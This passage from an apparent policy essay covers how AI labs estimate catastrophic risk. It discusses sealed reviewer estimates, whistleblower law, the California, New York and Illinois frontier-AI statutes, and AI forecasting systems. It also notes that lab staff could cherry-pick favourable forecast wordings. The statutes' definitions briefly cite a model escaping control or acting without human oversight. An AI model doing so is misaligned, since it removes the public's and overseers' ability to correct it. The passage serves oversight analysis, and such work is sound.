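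No lab seems to require sealed estimates in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have let METR examine their evidence, but METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports started from the company's own arguments. Reviewers who already had access would need only a few more days to write a list and probabilities before reading the lab's arguments. An early estimate by reviewers without access would be quick but poorly informed. Reviewers could give one estimate from public information, a second after seeing the raw test results, and a third after reading the lab's conclusions, so that everyone could see what changed their minds.

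### Protecting people who speak up

Whistleblower protection addresses only underreporting, and only when someone is worried enough to complain. The researcher who quietly writes 4% has no complaint to make. Protection might still make her colleagues more willing to object to a misleading report, but there is little evidence on whether it changes risk estimates.

California's law has protected some lab staff since January 2026. Covered employees can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Contractors build some of the labs' safety tests, but late amendments removed them from this protection, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. At Anthropic, the end of non-disparagement agreements should also make it easier to speak up.

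The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further, requiring large developers to let staff report dangers anonymously, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter, except to anyone a report accuses. But it gives these rights only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. That would include the colleague drafting the safety assessment, but the researcher, who builds the model, might not qualify and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

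The danger must also be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. A feeling that a risk estimate should be 20% instead of 4% may not meet that standard. These protections slow a lab down little, apart from the time it spends investigating reports that turn out to be wrong.

### What three states require

Other parts of the state laws apply to the company instead of the individual.

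| Law | Main duties of large developers | What they answer for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report before releasing a new model; send the state risk assessments; report serious incidents | Mostly disclosure, and method where they must follow their own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report a serious incident; no whistleblower section | Mostly disclosure, and method in the same way |
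| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | Similar duties, plus anonymous reporting by staff and an independent audit every year | Disclosure and, more than in the other states, method |

California State Assembly staff described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency. The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the bill's four main duties in *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and all four involve publishing or reporting. Companies send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

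Illinois is the only one of the three to require audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The auditor and the lab may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the lab may require them to read these on its premises and may limit their notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

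The auditor checks whether the lab complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. A lab could follow every step and pass the audit even if it had estimated a risk at 4% when the evidence supported 20%. The lab also chooses and pays the auditor, and auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiment were somewhat more lenient towards a company that had hired them.

None of the three laws requires a lab to state a probability that could be scored later. Labs must report serious incidents, and they can be penalized for failing to report one or for breaking their own frameworks, but other laws govern liability for the harm itself. All three forbid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The ban can therefore apply to a lab that publishes a figure it doesn't believe, but it does much less about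 a lab that has convinced itself of a wrong figure.

The legal definition of catastrophic risk is also a fixed list. The versions from Illinois and the New York State Senate (2026) cover a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. A lab that assesses only those dangers can comply with the law and still miss one that isn't on the list.

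Fines in New York and Illinois can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's legislature cut the state's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic was earning roughly $65 billion a year in September, so $1 million is about eight minutes of its revenue. Bad publicity or a lawsuit from investors would probably worry a lab more than these fines.

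### Forecasters without careers

An AI forecasting system has no bonus, manager or shares to influence its judgment of a lab's model. By mid-2026 some systems were about as accurate as skilled people on standard short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that its test could no longer distinguish the best systems from superforecasters. The top system came from Cassi AI, but systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also reached that level. Some startups build their forecasters partly on commercially available language models, so even a system from outside the labs may run partly on a lab's model.

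One weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from those. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that they mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating account for much of superforecasters' skill. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the comparison too. But professional forecasters still beat the bots in a spring tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus, where each question stayed open for only 90 minutes. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he changed his mind over the past year and now thinks the systems are close to the best human forecasters, though sometimes overconfident.

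Good Judgment's other objection, that AI forecasting systems can lean on market prices, matters more for labs. In earlier results, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had seen, so it was almost copying them. No market has a price for the chance that a particular unreleased model will cause serious harm within ten years, so a system that relied on markets would have little information to use.

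A lab also needs conditional forecasts, such as the probability of harm if it releases the model now versus in three months. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The institute is now preparing a new test and is also using a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

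Forecasts of AI progress are also weak. Alexander reports that this summer the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem this year, and it did so within months. Nobody can yet score AI forecasters on questions ten years ahead, because none has existed long enough.

AI forecasters are much faster and cheaper than human ones. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters takes weeks and thousands of dollars, while de Neufville says an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. A lab could ask an AI system about every release with little delay, and run it on its own computers to keep test results confidential.

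But the lab would still choose the system, the wording and the evidence. Staff who wanted a low number could rephrase the question until they got one. If five wordings gave 6%, 9%, 12%, 15% and 18%, the average would be 12%, but they could report only the 6%. An outside reviewer could prevent this by fixing the wording in advance and keeping every answer.
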